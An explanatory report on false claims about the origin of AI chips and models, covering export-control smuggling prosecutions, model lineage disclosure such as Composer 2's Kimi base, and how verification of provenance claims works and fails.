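# False Claims About the Origin of AI Chips and Models, and What They Do to Verification

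## What a provenance claim is, and who relies on it

The provenance of an AI chip or model is the history of who made it, what it was made from, and where it has been since. Most people who buy, license, count or regulate chips and models never see this history themselves and rely on a label, a shipping form or a company's announcement. Smugglers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on export-controlled chips with the name of a fake company, "Sandkyan", and tried to export them as generic computer parts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, as The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

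Legally, the two cases have little in common. The Sandkyan account comes from a criminal complaint, which is an accusation and not evidence. Nobody charged Cursor, and Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, described Cursor's use of the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Still, anyone who relied on the label or the launch announcement would have been wrong about where the chips or the model came from.

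### Chips, servers and models

An AI accelerator is a chip that can do a very large number of calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. According to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, a GPU needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory, storage and an operating system, so vendors often sell GPUs already mounted in racks of servers. A statement about hardware may therefore concern the chip, the server or the rack, and it can be right about one and wrong about another.

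Training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and inference is the later use of the trained model to answer questions or do tasks. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters, most of which are weights. Anyone who has the list can run the model. Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. (The files of Kimi K2.5 come to 595 gigabytes, as Willison noted.) Others keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send a question and get an answer back. The customer never handles the served model, meaning the one that produces the answers, and usually has little evidence beyond the seller's word of which model it is.

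Most developers build on a model that is already trained, called a base model. Further training that adapts it to a particular job is called fine-tuning. According to USCC, Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by the end of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The site's most downloaded model at that time was a video captioner that ByteDance had fine-tuned from a Qwen model. A base model can also be built on another model. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, which, by Kimi's description, builds on Kimi K2 with extra training on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text or image that a model processes. Such a chain of base models and training steps is called a model's lineage.

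Distillation is also part of a model's lineage, but it is harder to detect. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student copies none of the teacher's weights, and the developer may need only API access to the teacher. Anthropic and OpenAI say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. These accusations come from competitors, and distillation itself is an ordinary technique.

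### Five kinds of claim

The glossary entry *provenance* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the word as a chronology of "origin, development, ownership, location, and changes". That describes a complete history well, but it combines several facts that people check in quite different ways. Ecma's *Terms and definitions*, part of a standard for describing software components, has separate entries for the manufacturer, for a component's lineage, and for its origin and chain of custody, and the list for chips and models needs to be slightly longer.

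| Claim | About a chip | About a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This is the unit with that serial number | These are the published weights, or this is the model answering |
| Maker | Who designed it, who manufactured it, who assembled the server | Who trained it |
| Lineage | Seldom in dispute; the nearest thing is the origin of its parts | Which base models and training steps led to it |
| Location and user | Where it is and who operates it | Where it runs and who has access |
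| Quantity | How many there are | How much computing went into it |

Some questions about a chip's origin have more than one true answer. Nvidia designs its GPUs and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures them, so "who made this chip?" can mean either who designed it or who manufactured it.

Suppose a reseller supplies a server with eight Nvidia GPUs to a customer in Ohio. One of the GPUs has a serial number that matches Nvidia's records. The claims about identity, maker and quantity are all true. But the customer in Ohio was a front, and the server is running in Shenzhen. Examining the chip's markings would not reveal this, because the markings are genuine.

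Suppose a developer truthfully says that its own engineers trained its coding model in its own data centre and that this model answers every customer's question. It also says that it trained the model from scratch, when in fact it fine-tuned somebody else's open weights. Its claims about identity and location are true, but its claim about lineage is false. Its claim about quantity is probably false too, because a developer that hides its base model will tend to report only the computing it did itself. In the Composer 2 case, The Decoder reported that a Cursor employee put the base model's share at roughly a quarter of the pretraining. A reader who did not know there was a base model could not have known to add that share.

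### Who depends on these claims

Governments that control exports rely on provenance claims most formally. An export licence is permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for AI chips. BIS distinguishes between the purchaser, the party abroad that buys the goods; the intermediate consignee, which takes possession only to pass them on; the ultimate consignee, which receives them; and the end-user, which finally uses them. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared. It can happen at any of these points even when the other parties behave properly.

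Sellers rely on the same statements, often with less power to check them. After the Sandkyan charges, Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advised companies to identify the end-user of AI chips even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for end-use certificates. It also reports that on the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips involved, to approved customers in China. Provenance remains as important under looser rules like these, because when a chip may go to some buyers in a country but not others, the licence depends less on what the chip is and more on who will have it.

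Claims about a model's origin matter to customers, who may want to know whose model is handling their data or writing their code, and to the developer of a base model, who may have a right to credit under its licence. Claims about both chips and models matter to analysts who do compute accounting, which means estimating how much computing power exists, who holds it and how much went into a given model. The parties to any international agreement that limited chips or models would also depend on these claims.

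### What counts as misrepresentation

Provenance misrepresentation is a statement about a chip's or model's history that someone else relies on and that is false or materially incomplete. A statement is materially incomplete if the missing fact could change what that person does. The definition doesn't depend on motive, and it excludes several things that people often mention alongside provenance misrepresentation.

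A counterfeiter passes off an unauthorised or altered part as the genuine product of a respected manufacturer. The alleged smugglers in the Sandkyan case did the opposite, giving the genuine product a worthless name. Both misrepresent hardware by relabelling it, which means replacing the marks or paperwork that identify it with false ones. But the usual defence against counterfeits is to test whether a part marked "Nvidia" really comes from Nvidia, and a buyer or customs officer who tests only those parts will not check a box marked "Sandkyan".

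White-labelling is selling another maker's product under one's own name, with or without permission. With permission it is ordinary commerce, as when a contract manufacturer produces goods for a better-known brand, and the brand alone is not a claim about who made them. Some companies remove any doubt, as NVIDIA does by offering Kimi K2.5 through its own API with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. Without such a notice, customers may not know that someone else made the product, even if the maker has given the seller permission.

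Omissions are harder to judge, because everyone leaves something out. Export law ties the duty to disclose to particular documents and purposes. BIS's *Part 764* forbids anyone to make a false or misleading statement, or to conceal a material fact, in connection with an export or its paperwork. The University of Washington's *Misrepresentation and omission of facts (ITAR)* reproduces the parallel rule for arms exports, which also covers "omitting a material fact." BIS also treats a statement as continuing in effect, so an exporter who named the end-user truthfully must report at once on learning that the facts or intentions have changed. A company launching a product has no such continuing duty, so an omission there is misrepresentation only when what the company did say would lead a reasonable reader to a wrong conclusion that matters.

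An honest error falls within the definition until it is corrected. A clerk who types the wrong destination misleads the licensing officer just as a smuggler does, though the clerk is less to blame. BIS lets companies report immaterial filing errors and accidental record-keeping failures in a short form, several at a time, while a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. Anyone assessing a case has to establish the falsehood and the intent separately, and the evidence for the falsehood is usually much better.

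Three examples put some strain on the definition.

A company can name its base model and still sell the result under its own brand. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published after the launch, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes the training that Cursor added. That is enough to trace the weights, since Moonshot has published the step before it. The training data is harder to trace. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, on the successor Composer 2.5, gives Kimi's open weights as the starting point and lists the additional training data as undisclosed. That gap doesn't matter to someone asking whose weights these are, but someone who wants to rule out distillation, for this or any other model, needs to know what the training data was.

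Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 and sells it through an API under its own name without mentioning Kimi. The licence, which Willison quotes, requires a product to display the name "Kimi K2.5" only if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The *Modified MIT License* for the earlier Kimi K2 also requires a copyright notice in every copy of the software, but a start-up that sends customers only the model's answers distributes no copies. On a plain reading, then, a small firm may leave Kimi unmentioned, and doing only that is not misrepresentation because it gives no one a statement to rely on. If the firm writes "trained from scratch" on its website, or answers "none" when a customer asks about base models, that is misrepresentation. The licence is no defence, because Moonshot can waive its own claim to credit but not the customer's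 interest in a true answer. Licence terms also differ between versions, so a claim about which model a product uses can determine which terms apply. The later Kimi K3 licence, Willison reports, requires a separate agreement for large businesses that host the model for others.

The last example is a chip with an accurate label and false papers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, before any Sandkyan label appeared, the conspirators obtained the GPUs through straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of someone they conceal, and falsely indicated that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. An inspector who opened a box at that stage would presumably have found Nvidia chips with Nvidia labels, as invoiced. The misrepresentation was already complete because it concerned the user, so provenance can be falsified without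 relabelling the chip.

### Declaring and checking

Under export controls and arms agreements, one party declares facts and another checks them. The rules for this are called a verification regime, the party making a claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. Nuclear inspectors have done this the longest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, checks each declaration for correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and completeness (whether the state declared everything it should have).

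For about twenty years the agency's inspections concentrated on declared material at declared sites. Completeness became a more important question after 1991, when the agency discovered that Iraq had a clandestine weapons programme elsewhere. IAEA (2022), the current edition of its safeguards glossary, describes how a reform begun in 1993 aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to a model protocol giving inspectors wider access to information and places.

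Correctness is easier to verify than completeness because the verifier has a list to check. They can read serial numbers or ask for attestation, which is evidence, usually signed with a cryptographic key, that a device or program is what someone says it is. There is no such list for checking completeness. An earlier IAEA paper concluded that inspectors cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, and the agency still says it can offer credible assurance but not absolute assurance.

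Methods of concealing nuclear material carry over to chips fairly directly. The IAEA's list of these methods includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of missing ones, and material borrowed from another site for the duration of an inspection. The counterpart of a dummy fuel assembly is a dummy server, a non-working replica that replaces a real one. It makes that site's declaration incorrect, and the declaration that should cover the real server's new location is probably incomplete. A verifier who counts chips at each site without recording which ones they are could count borrowed chips twice, so a false identity would produce a false quantity.

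A launch announcement can be accurate but incomplete. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Cursor's original post gave the price and benchmark scores but did not mention Kimi, so readers would not learn the model's lineage even if every figure was right. Relabelling GPUs makes records both inaccurate and incomplete, because the GPUs are listed as "generic computer parts" and are missing from the record of exported GPUs. A verifier who checked only the GPUs on that record would miss the relabelled ones.

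## Chips shipped under a false name or to a false destination

US export controls require exporters to state what the goods are, where they are going and who will use them. Most of the checks compare one document with another, and only a few involve inspecting the hardware. In two American cases, people allegedly evaded different parts of this system. In the Sandkyan case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, smugglers allegedly misnamed real Nvidia chips. In the Supermicro-linked case, the defendants allegedly named the servers correctly but ordered them for a company that was not the real buyer, and then showed auditors replicas.

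### How US export controls check a sale

The exporter first classifies the product under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code the Commerce Department gives each type of controlled goods according to its technical characteristics. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by BIS special agent Tyler Fox against one of the Gatekeeper defendants, sets out the rules for AI chips. The controls cover any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4800 or more, as well as chips that score as low as 1600 if they are fast enough for their size.

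A chip's export-control code depends on the form in which it is sold. A single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, is 3A090.a. A baseboard, the circuit board that joins eight A100s, is 4A090.a, and a Supermicro server built around that baseboard is 5A002.z. All three needed a licence for mainland China or Hong Kong throughout the period of the alleged conspiracy. A sale inside the United States needed none, and neither, according to Fox, did a sale to a customer in Taiwan or Thailand. A smuggler who names a false buyer in one of those places may therefore avoid applying for a licence.

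The exporter or its freight forwarder must file a form called Electronic Export Information with US customs for any export that is worth $2,500 or more or needs a licence. Filing false information is a crime, but the filer is also the party with the motive to do it.

Sellers' compliance staff ask who the end user is, refuse customers they distrust and sometimes visit the warehouse where a customer says it keeps the machines. Commerce Department officers can also visit after delivery, in what they call a post-shipment verification.

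| Check | Who makes it | What it relies on | How defendants allegedly got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and export filing | Exporter, then customs | The exporter's description and ECCN | Calling GPUs "adapters" and leaving the ECCN blank |
| Licence | BIS | An application | Not applying |
| End-user review | Seller | Purchase orders, certificates, the buyer's answers | Buying through a shell or pass-through company |
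| Warehouse audit | Seller | Serial-number labels on the machines | Showing dummy servers |
| Post-shipment verification | Commerce Department | The same labels, and what people on site say | Reusing the dummies with other labels |

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Its headline figure of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs comes from the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty with his company, Hao Global, on 10 October 2025. The figure includes chips that Hsu and others tried but failed to export. According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth and paid $53 million, about a third. Hao Global had been inactive for ten years when he began, and he ran it from a vacant office suite.

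In early 2026, The Wire China used court papers to trace the purchases to Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware to other companies. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips. For the first order, 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, he told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American, though the buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina in November 2024, and they went through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the deception.

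He next ordered 300 baseboards for $55.6 million, this time telling Lenovo that the end-user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents intercepted the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors say the network then sent shipments through warehouses around New York, where workers changed the labels.

Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small New York IT company, allegedly directed those workers through a group chat. On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched two of them at a New Jersey warehouse covering Nvidia's product codes with pre-printed "SANDKYAN" labels. One told the agent the change was for "export purposes". By the next day the boxes had new serial numbers, QR codes and the description "Adapter Group", and someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape.

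The export filings matched the labels. Fox reports that from 12 March to at least 13 May, a New York shipping company filed exports of "adapter group" and similar goods to a freight facility near Toronto's airport. The company listed the goods as needing no licence and left the ECCN field blank. Fox treats the blank field as a sign of concealment. But an exporter of real adapters might also have left it blank, which would make the filings easy to miss among honest ones. Agents searched for the filings only after a tip led them to the warehouse. The address of the American company named on the Canadian filings was a co-working space, where nobody had heard of the company.

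Relabelling also made the goods harder to identify once the government had them. Agents valued the hardware from the New Jersey warehouse at about $30.3 million. It included 91 H200 baseboards, along with 23 Nvidia baseboards whose part and model agents could not determine because of the altered labels.

Believing that the undercover agent had stolen the goods, the supposed owners offered $1 million for their return and insisted on inspecting them first. Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia IT company with a Chinese parent, allegedly organised the six inspectors, who opened every box on 27 May while agents watched. The inspectors carried photographs of the boards under both sets of labels and a list that included 43 A100 modules. Agents had identified 20 A100 baseboards and had left another 23 boards unidentified. Those add up to 43, and the agents' list has the same total number of entries as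 the inspectors' list, so the unidentified boards were very likely A100s.

According to Fox, the inspection was the buyers' own, and they wanted to know whether they were getting their chips back. That account doesn't support Arnold & Porter's description of these events as sham inspections meant to mislead US authorities. The alleged deception of officials came later, after BIS had announced the detention. In June, according to Fox, Yuan and two senior employees of the parent company discussed possible purchase chains that would make his firm the customer. A document in their group chat included a warning that a Colorado company in the chain was a shell that could not withstand BIS scrutiny, and a suggestion to build it a simple website. Yuan objected in a voice note that the dates on the papers were wrong and that manipulating them would be obvious.

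The group also had doubts about the invented brand. A contact in China wanted an employee to replace the Nvidia labels on a separate batch of 85 A100s in the Virginia office with false ones. The employee, who was by then giving information to agents, removed the Nvidia labels but did not add the false ones. He understood that Yuan thought the substitutes would look suspicious. Days later, agents found the chips in a New Jersey warehouse, labeled as "contactor controllers" and bound for a German company. After the agents' visit, the destination on the papers changed to Taiwan. BIS detained the shipment before it flew, and on 10 June agents opened all 26 boxes and found the GPUs.

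The evidence for the relabelling is strong because an agent saw it happen. Yuan's knowledge and intent are harder to establish. Fox relies on translated chat messages and on an informant's understanding of what Yuan wanted, and he wrote the complaint only to show probable cause. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty, and The Wire China reported that they faced a jury trial in Houston. Hsu was due for sentencing on 18 February 2026.

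### The Supermicro-linked indictment

Supermicro, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia GPUs. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded it and sat on its board, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they called a "fixer". Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

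The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, after which a logistics firm moved them into unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. False records given to Supermicro's compliance staff listed Company-1 as the end user.

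Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the amount smuggled, but in the release it is the total purchased. The release says that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors may well believe that nearly all of the rest were diverted too, but they have published a more exact figure only for those weeks.

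With the real machines gone, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for Company-1 to show visitors, including at a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025. Some of the dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which suggests that the August audit had not exposed them. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the inspection as a post-shipment verification in December 2025.

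An auditor can match the serial number on every sticker to the sales records without seeing a single real server, because the stickers can be attached to dummies. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the dummies, and so would asking each machine for an attestation signed with a key inside its chips. Counting by eye would not have exposed them, though an auditor facing a warehouse of sealed boxes is tempted to do only that.

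On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment had also accused him of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The plea makes it much harder to doubt that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. According to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after it emerged that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro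 for material that might help his defence.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and a customer, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, to a technology diversion case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies as a front for orders that were really for Megaspeed and customers in China. The authorities regard him as a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

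In the new allegations, a compliance check worked at first. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of agency reports and official statements, the server maker placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. A hold blocks orders under a particular name, so if an insider supplies another name, compliance staff have a new customer to investigate and no reason to connect it with the old one.

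Supermicro said in March that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the government (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). It put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun, and Liaw has since left the board. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Prosecutors broadly agree with Supermicro that its compliance team was a target of the deception. But a compliance team would find it awkward to police a co-founder who sits on the board, and the August statement does not cover former leaders.

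Nvidia told Gerut that diversion is "a losing proposition across the board" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement is rigorous and effective. It put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Shortly before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to find out whether Megaspeed had. Huang has acknowledged an affair with a Megaspeed executive, so his assurance carries less weight than an independent review would. The attorney general said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Megaspeed has called itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says it is conducting an internal inquiry.

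### Other prosecutions

A week after Liaw's arrest, prosecutors announced another case involving Supermicro servers, these allegedly routed through Thailand. They charged three people and did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors blacked out the vendor's name on a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 but left the model number visible, and the number matches a Supermicro server. If the order was part of the alleged scheme, someone was trying the Thailand route less than two months after BIS widened its controls in November 2023.

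Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026 with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). One worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. On 1 October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries.

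In most of these cases the hardware went, or was supposed to go, to a country where it needed no licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has since said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. With a licence requirement, someone must describe the sale to BIS before the goods leave. This would have caught Company-1 only if reviewers had questioned whether it was the real end-user, and Supermicro's compliance staff had already received false answers to that question.

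### Using chips without moving them

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without owning them by renting time on servers in another country over the internet. An inspector could check every rack and find nothing false, because the chips are at the location listed in the export papers, their serial numbers are genuine, and the data centre that bought them operates them.

Export paperwork usually doesn't identify a data centre's customers, because it deals with goods and the party that takes delivery of them, and a cloud customer never takes delivery. In one of the cover stories in Fox's complaint, the group discussed what to write for the detained servers, and the suggested end-user entry was "local services, computing power rental". Even if true, that entry would not show who was renting the computing power.

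According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce it, officials will need different evidence, such as customer contracts, payment records and logs of who used how many GPUs for how long. The data centre operator holds most of this evidence and has an interest in keeping the customer. A front company can also open a cloud account more easily than it can take delivery of servers. But the operator can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody outside China can recall servers already shipped there.

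Location checks, whether by inspectors or by the chip itself, do nothing about remote use, because the chips are where they are reported to be. They would help only by making it harder to ship chips to China while still reporting them as installed in Malaysia.

### How much smuggling there is

The simplest way to estimate the total value of these shipments is to add up the amounts in the prosecutions. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) does this for four American cases with eleven defendants, the oldest involving a Tampa real-estate firm. The sum appears to consist of Gatekeeper's $160 million, Lui's $300 million, the $510 million from a few weeks of the Supermicro-linked case, and a small remainder for Tampa. If so, replacing the $510 million with the value of everything Company-1 bought, a figure from the same indictment, would triple the total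 to almost $3 billion.

Either total leaves out undetected shipments, and detection has depended partly on luck. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that someone reported the Gatekeeper chips "out of the goodness of their heart". He favours paying whistleblowers. The total also counts seized shipments along with completed ones, although the seized chips never added to China's computing power.

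Estimates that include undetected smuggling have very wide ranges. Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The 7,000 chips in Hsu's plea agreement are a twentieth of that median. The Supermicro-linked case is much larger. At Hsu's average price of about $23,000 a chip, its $2.5 billion would buy about 110,000 GPUs. The true number is probably well below that, because server prices include other components and the newer B200 chips cost more, but it is plausibly in the tens of thousands. If most of those servers did go to China, one pass-through company accounted for a large share of the median estimate, and the lower end of the range looks too low.

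Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are of little use. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres out of smuggled parts is "a nonstarter" on technical and economic grounds, because data centres are complex systems and Nvidia will not repair restricted products. This argument is more convincing for loose boards in relabelled boxes than for complete servers, which Company-1 ordered by the thousand. Buyers who spent hundreds of millions of dollars in three weeks evidently expected the machines to run without Nvidia's help.

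How large the problem looks also depends on the comparison. Company-1's purchases of $2.5 billion over two years are well under one per cent of the current AI building boom, which Gerut puts at $700 billion. But they equal almost a fifth of the $13 billion in orders that she reports Supermicro had for one line of Nvidia products, which is a large amount for one customer whose end use was allegedly fictitious.

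Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs that the most advanced models need. He thinks a few thousand chips could still matter to research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller machines. Nvidia disputes the point about military users, saying China has "more than enough domestic chips" for that purpose. Heim expects some smuggling to continue however carefully sellers check their customers, and he does not think eliminating it would be worth the cost.

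## Hardware whose maker is misstated

The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly hid Nvidia's name to get its chips past customs. Other people claim to have made hardware that someone else made, or order it from a factory while concealing who it is for. Their false claim is some version of "we made this", which can mean different things for an AI chip.

A designer draws the circuits, and a foundry prints them on silicon wafers, which are cut into pieces called dies. A memory company supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor, and a packager combines the processor and memory in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that people use "chip" loosely for both the die and the finished package.

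Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its leading AI processor in 2025. But the Canadian firm TechInsights took several samples apart and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). For those samples, the label "Chinese chip" is accurate for the designer but not for the foundry or the memory suppliers.

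### Finished products passed off as original work

In 2003 Chen Jin, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented the Hanxin, a processor for signals such as sound, as a Chinese invention. He became a national hero almost overnight, according to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006). The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006) reports that the state funded the work and that the Hanxin family grew to four generations.

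The Hanxin was a Motorola DSP 56800E with Motorola's markings sanded off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reports that the object displayed at the launch, which top officials attended, was a painted piece of metal. The false claim to have made the chip deceived the officials who paid for the research.

One of Chen's assistants exposed the fraud, although a laboratory with a sample could have compared the silicon with Motorola's. The assistant, apparently afraid of being implicated, posted an account on a Xinhua bulletin board on 17 January 2006. The science ministry opened an inquiry that month. On 12 May the university announced that the chips were fake and that it had dismissed Chen, as Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reported.

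Internet users were much quicker to identify the robot dog shown at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Neha Singh, a professor at Galgotias University, told the state broadcaster that the university's Centre of Excellence had developed the dog, called Orion. Viewers recognised it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree sells from $1,600, according to Fortune (2026). The day after the interview, officials ordered the university to take down its stand. Alt News reported that India's IT minister had also shared pictures of the dog in a post, which he later deleted, praising India's "sovereign models".

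Nobody disputes who made the robot dog. Singh said she had never explicitly claimed it as the university's own, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account of the interview. The Hitavada's *Galgotias asked to leave AI Summit* (2026) reports that the university said it had "not built" the robot, then apologised and called its representative "ill-informed". The misattribution may therefore have been a mistake rather than deliberate. It was easy to catch because the Go2 is a common product with a distinctive body, whereas chip packages look much alike.

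### The dies that Sophgo ordered

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend 910, and when a successor, the 910B, appeared, reports attributed it to SMIC, China's leading foundry. In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one Huawei accelerator and found a 910B made by TSMC. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources because the teardown report was not public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Huawei responded that the 910B does not exist.

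TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and Sophgo denied any link with Huawei (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*). The fullest official accusation is in a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). He wrote that Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products and diverted them, giving Huawei "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024. If he is right, Sophgo misled TSMC about whose design it was and who would use it, and indirectly misled everyone who took the 910B as proof of what Chinese foundries could do.

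The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave the most specific estimate of the quantity, more than 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder. The $500 million figure in Moolenaar's letter also comes from SemiAnalysis, so neither figure independently confirms the other. Together they imply about $170 a die.

The evidence is mixed on whether TSMC should have recognized the chip as Huawei's. Tom's Hardware argued in 2024 that Huawei could not possibly have slipped so complex a processor past the foundry through an intermediary. That argument is weaker if the order covered only the compute die, without the input-output die and memory that complete an Ascend. The new die also wasn't a copy of the original. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, a Tom's Hardware article written when SMIC was still credited with making the 910B, compared photographs of the two and found fewer cores in the 910B and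 significant differences in layout. But TSMC had made the original, and a foundry has the complete layout of everything it prints. In August 2026 Moolenaar wrote that TSMC still faced a potential penalty of $1 billion.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), calls Huawei's intermediary a "shell entity", while Moolenaar calls Sophgo a design firm. The difference matters because a shell company may fail a customer check of its offices and staff, while a working chip designer passes and has an ordinary reason to order advanced wafers.

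### What a teardown can establish

In a teardown, analysts open the package, photograph the dies and examine their structure under microscopes. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* lists the features the firm identifies from a die, including the manufacturing process, the stack of metal wiring layers and the type of memory cell. These features depend largely on the foundry. The floorplan, meaning where the cores and interfaces sit, comes from the designer and can look much the same whichever foundry makes the chip. Photographs of the 910B's layout could therefore identify a Huawei design without showing who manufactured it.

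Repainting a package or sanding off its marks does not change the silicon inside, so a teardown is good evidence against a false claim about the foundry. A teardown would have exposed the Hanxin fraud, but it does not show who placed the order. TechInsights could trace the die to TSMC, but the link to Sophgo came from matching the die with an order, and only the foundry and its customer would normally have that record.

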